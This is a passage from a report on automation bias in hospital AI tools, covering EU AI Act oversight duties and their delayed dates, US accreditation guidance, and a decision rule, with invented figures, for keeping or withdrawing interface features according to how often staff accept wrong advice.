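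The second column lists only people and companies. Courts may divide liability differently, but the table shows staff whose job it is to prevent each failure. The hospital's forms should match it, and no document should list the model as a reviewer. A sign-off form can have a space for the manager to write what she checked, such as "I compared each grant with its award letter", instead of a box marked "approved". An incident form can have a field for what the AI displayed, with "nothing" as a possible answer.

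### What the law and health-sector guidance require

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable those people to keep in mind that they may come to follow the system's output without thinking or trust it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

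The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for hospitals and employers that use such systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines one, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. To compare reliance from one year to the next, a hospital would need to keep some records longer, where data-protection law allows it.

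Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruiting and managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices that need outside assessment. An assistant that only drafts budgets probably falls under neither annex. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, which could reduce the duties for some medical systems.

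The rules apply to systems already on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Employers must already support their staff's AI literacy, though the amended duty does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Judging by the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, awareness of automation bias is probably a weak safeguard. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing how design and context cause the bias. Neither article explicitly requires a hospital to measure how often its staff accept wrong advice. But a provider could include that measurement in its instructions for use, which Article 26 would then oblige the hospital to follow.

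In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The American Hospital Association's notice *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025) reports that the guidance recommends local validation and monitoring. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, monitoring includes comparing outputs with known data, assessing relevant outcomes and assessing users' confidence in the tools. Another firm, Duane Morris, lists a dashboard and a process for reporting errors to leaders and vendors. Of these items, users' confidence is the closest to reliance, but it is an attitude, not a behavior. To measure reliance itself, the dashboard could include how often users accept the tool's output in test cases where it is right and in those where it is wrong.

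### When to keep, change or withdraw an ethical feature

A hospital can compare a system with and without a particular feature, using the harm from rejecting one right recommendation as its unit. As before, *k* is the relative harm of accepting a wrong one:

$$\text{change in harm} = k \times \text{extra wrong advice accepted} - \text{extra right advice accepted} + \text{cost of time}$$

The rule has four parts:

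1. Keep the feature if harm falls, or if any rise stays within a limit set beforehand.
2. If harm rises by more than that and the feature fulfils a professional duty, change how the system fulfils it and test again.
3. If harm rises by more than that and the feature only advertises the system's ethics, withdraw it.
4. If the result is too uncertain, collect more data before extending the feature to more staff.

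The figures below are invented. The clinical system recommends drugs and is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Its *k* is set at 10 and its limit at 10 units. The managerial system drafts budgets and gets 970 of 1,000 lines right. Its unit is one hour, which is the time a needless correction wastes. A missed error wastes 20 hours.

| Feature | Wrong items accepted | Right items accepted | Cost of time | Change in harm | Decision |
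|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent reminder beside each drug recommendation | 40% → 52% | 90% → 92% | 0 | +41 | Change |
| Same reminder after the physician has chosen the drug | 40% → 41% | 90% → 90% | 0 | +5 | Keep |
| Banner saying the budget tool follows a code of integrity | 50% → 60% | 96% → 97% | 0 | +50 | Withdraw |
| Notes of doubt beside particular budget lines | 50% → 35% | 96% → 95% | 10 | −70 | Keep |

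With the reminder beside the recommendation, physicians accept six more wrong recommendations and 19 more right ones, so the feature does net harm when *k* is above about 3.2. The patient still needs to know what the drug will feel like and agree to it, so the hospital keeps the reminder but moves it to a later screen, where it can no longer make adenosine look like the better choice. Reliably distinguishing 40% from 52% takes about 270 independent decisions on wrong advice for each version, so a small hospital would have to pool its results with others.

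With the banner, managers make about ten fewer needless corrections but miss three more errors, and no professional duty requires the banner. The notes of doubt take ten hours to read and lead to about ten more needless corrections, but managers catch between four and five more errors. The hospital keeps the notes and requires finance officers to copy them into every summary, so that the manager who signs the budget sees the note beside the one-off grant.
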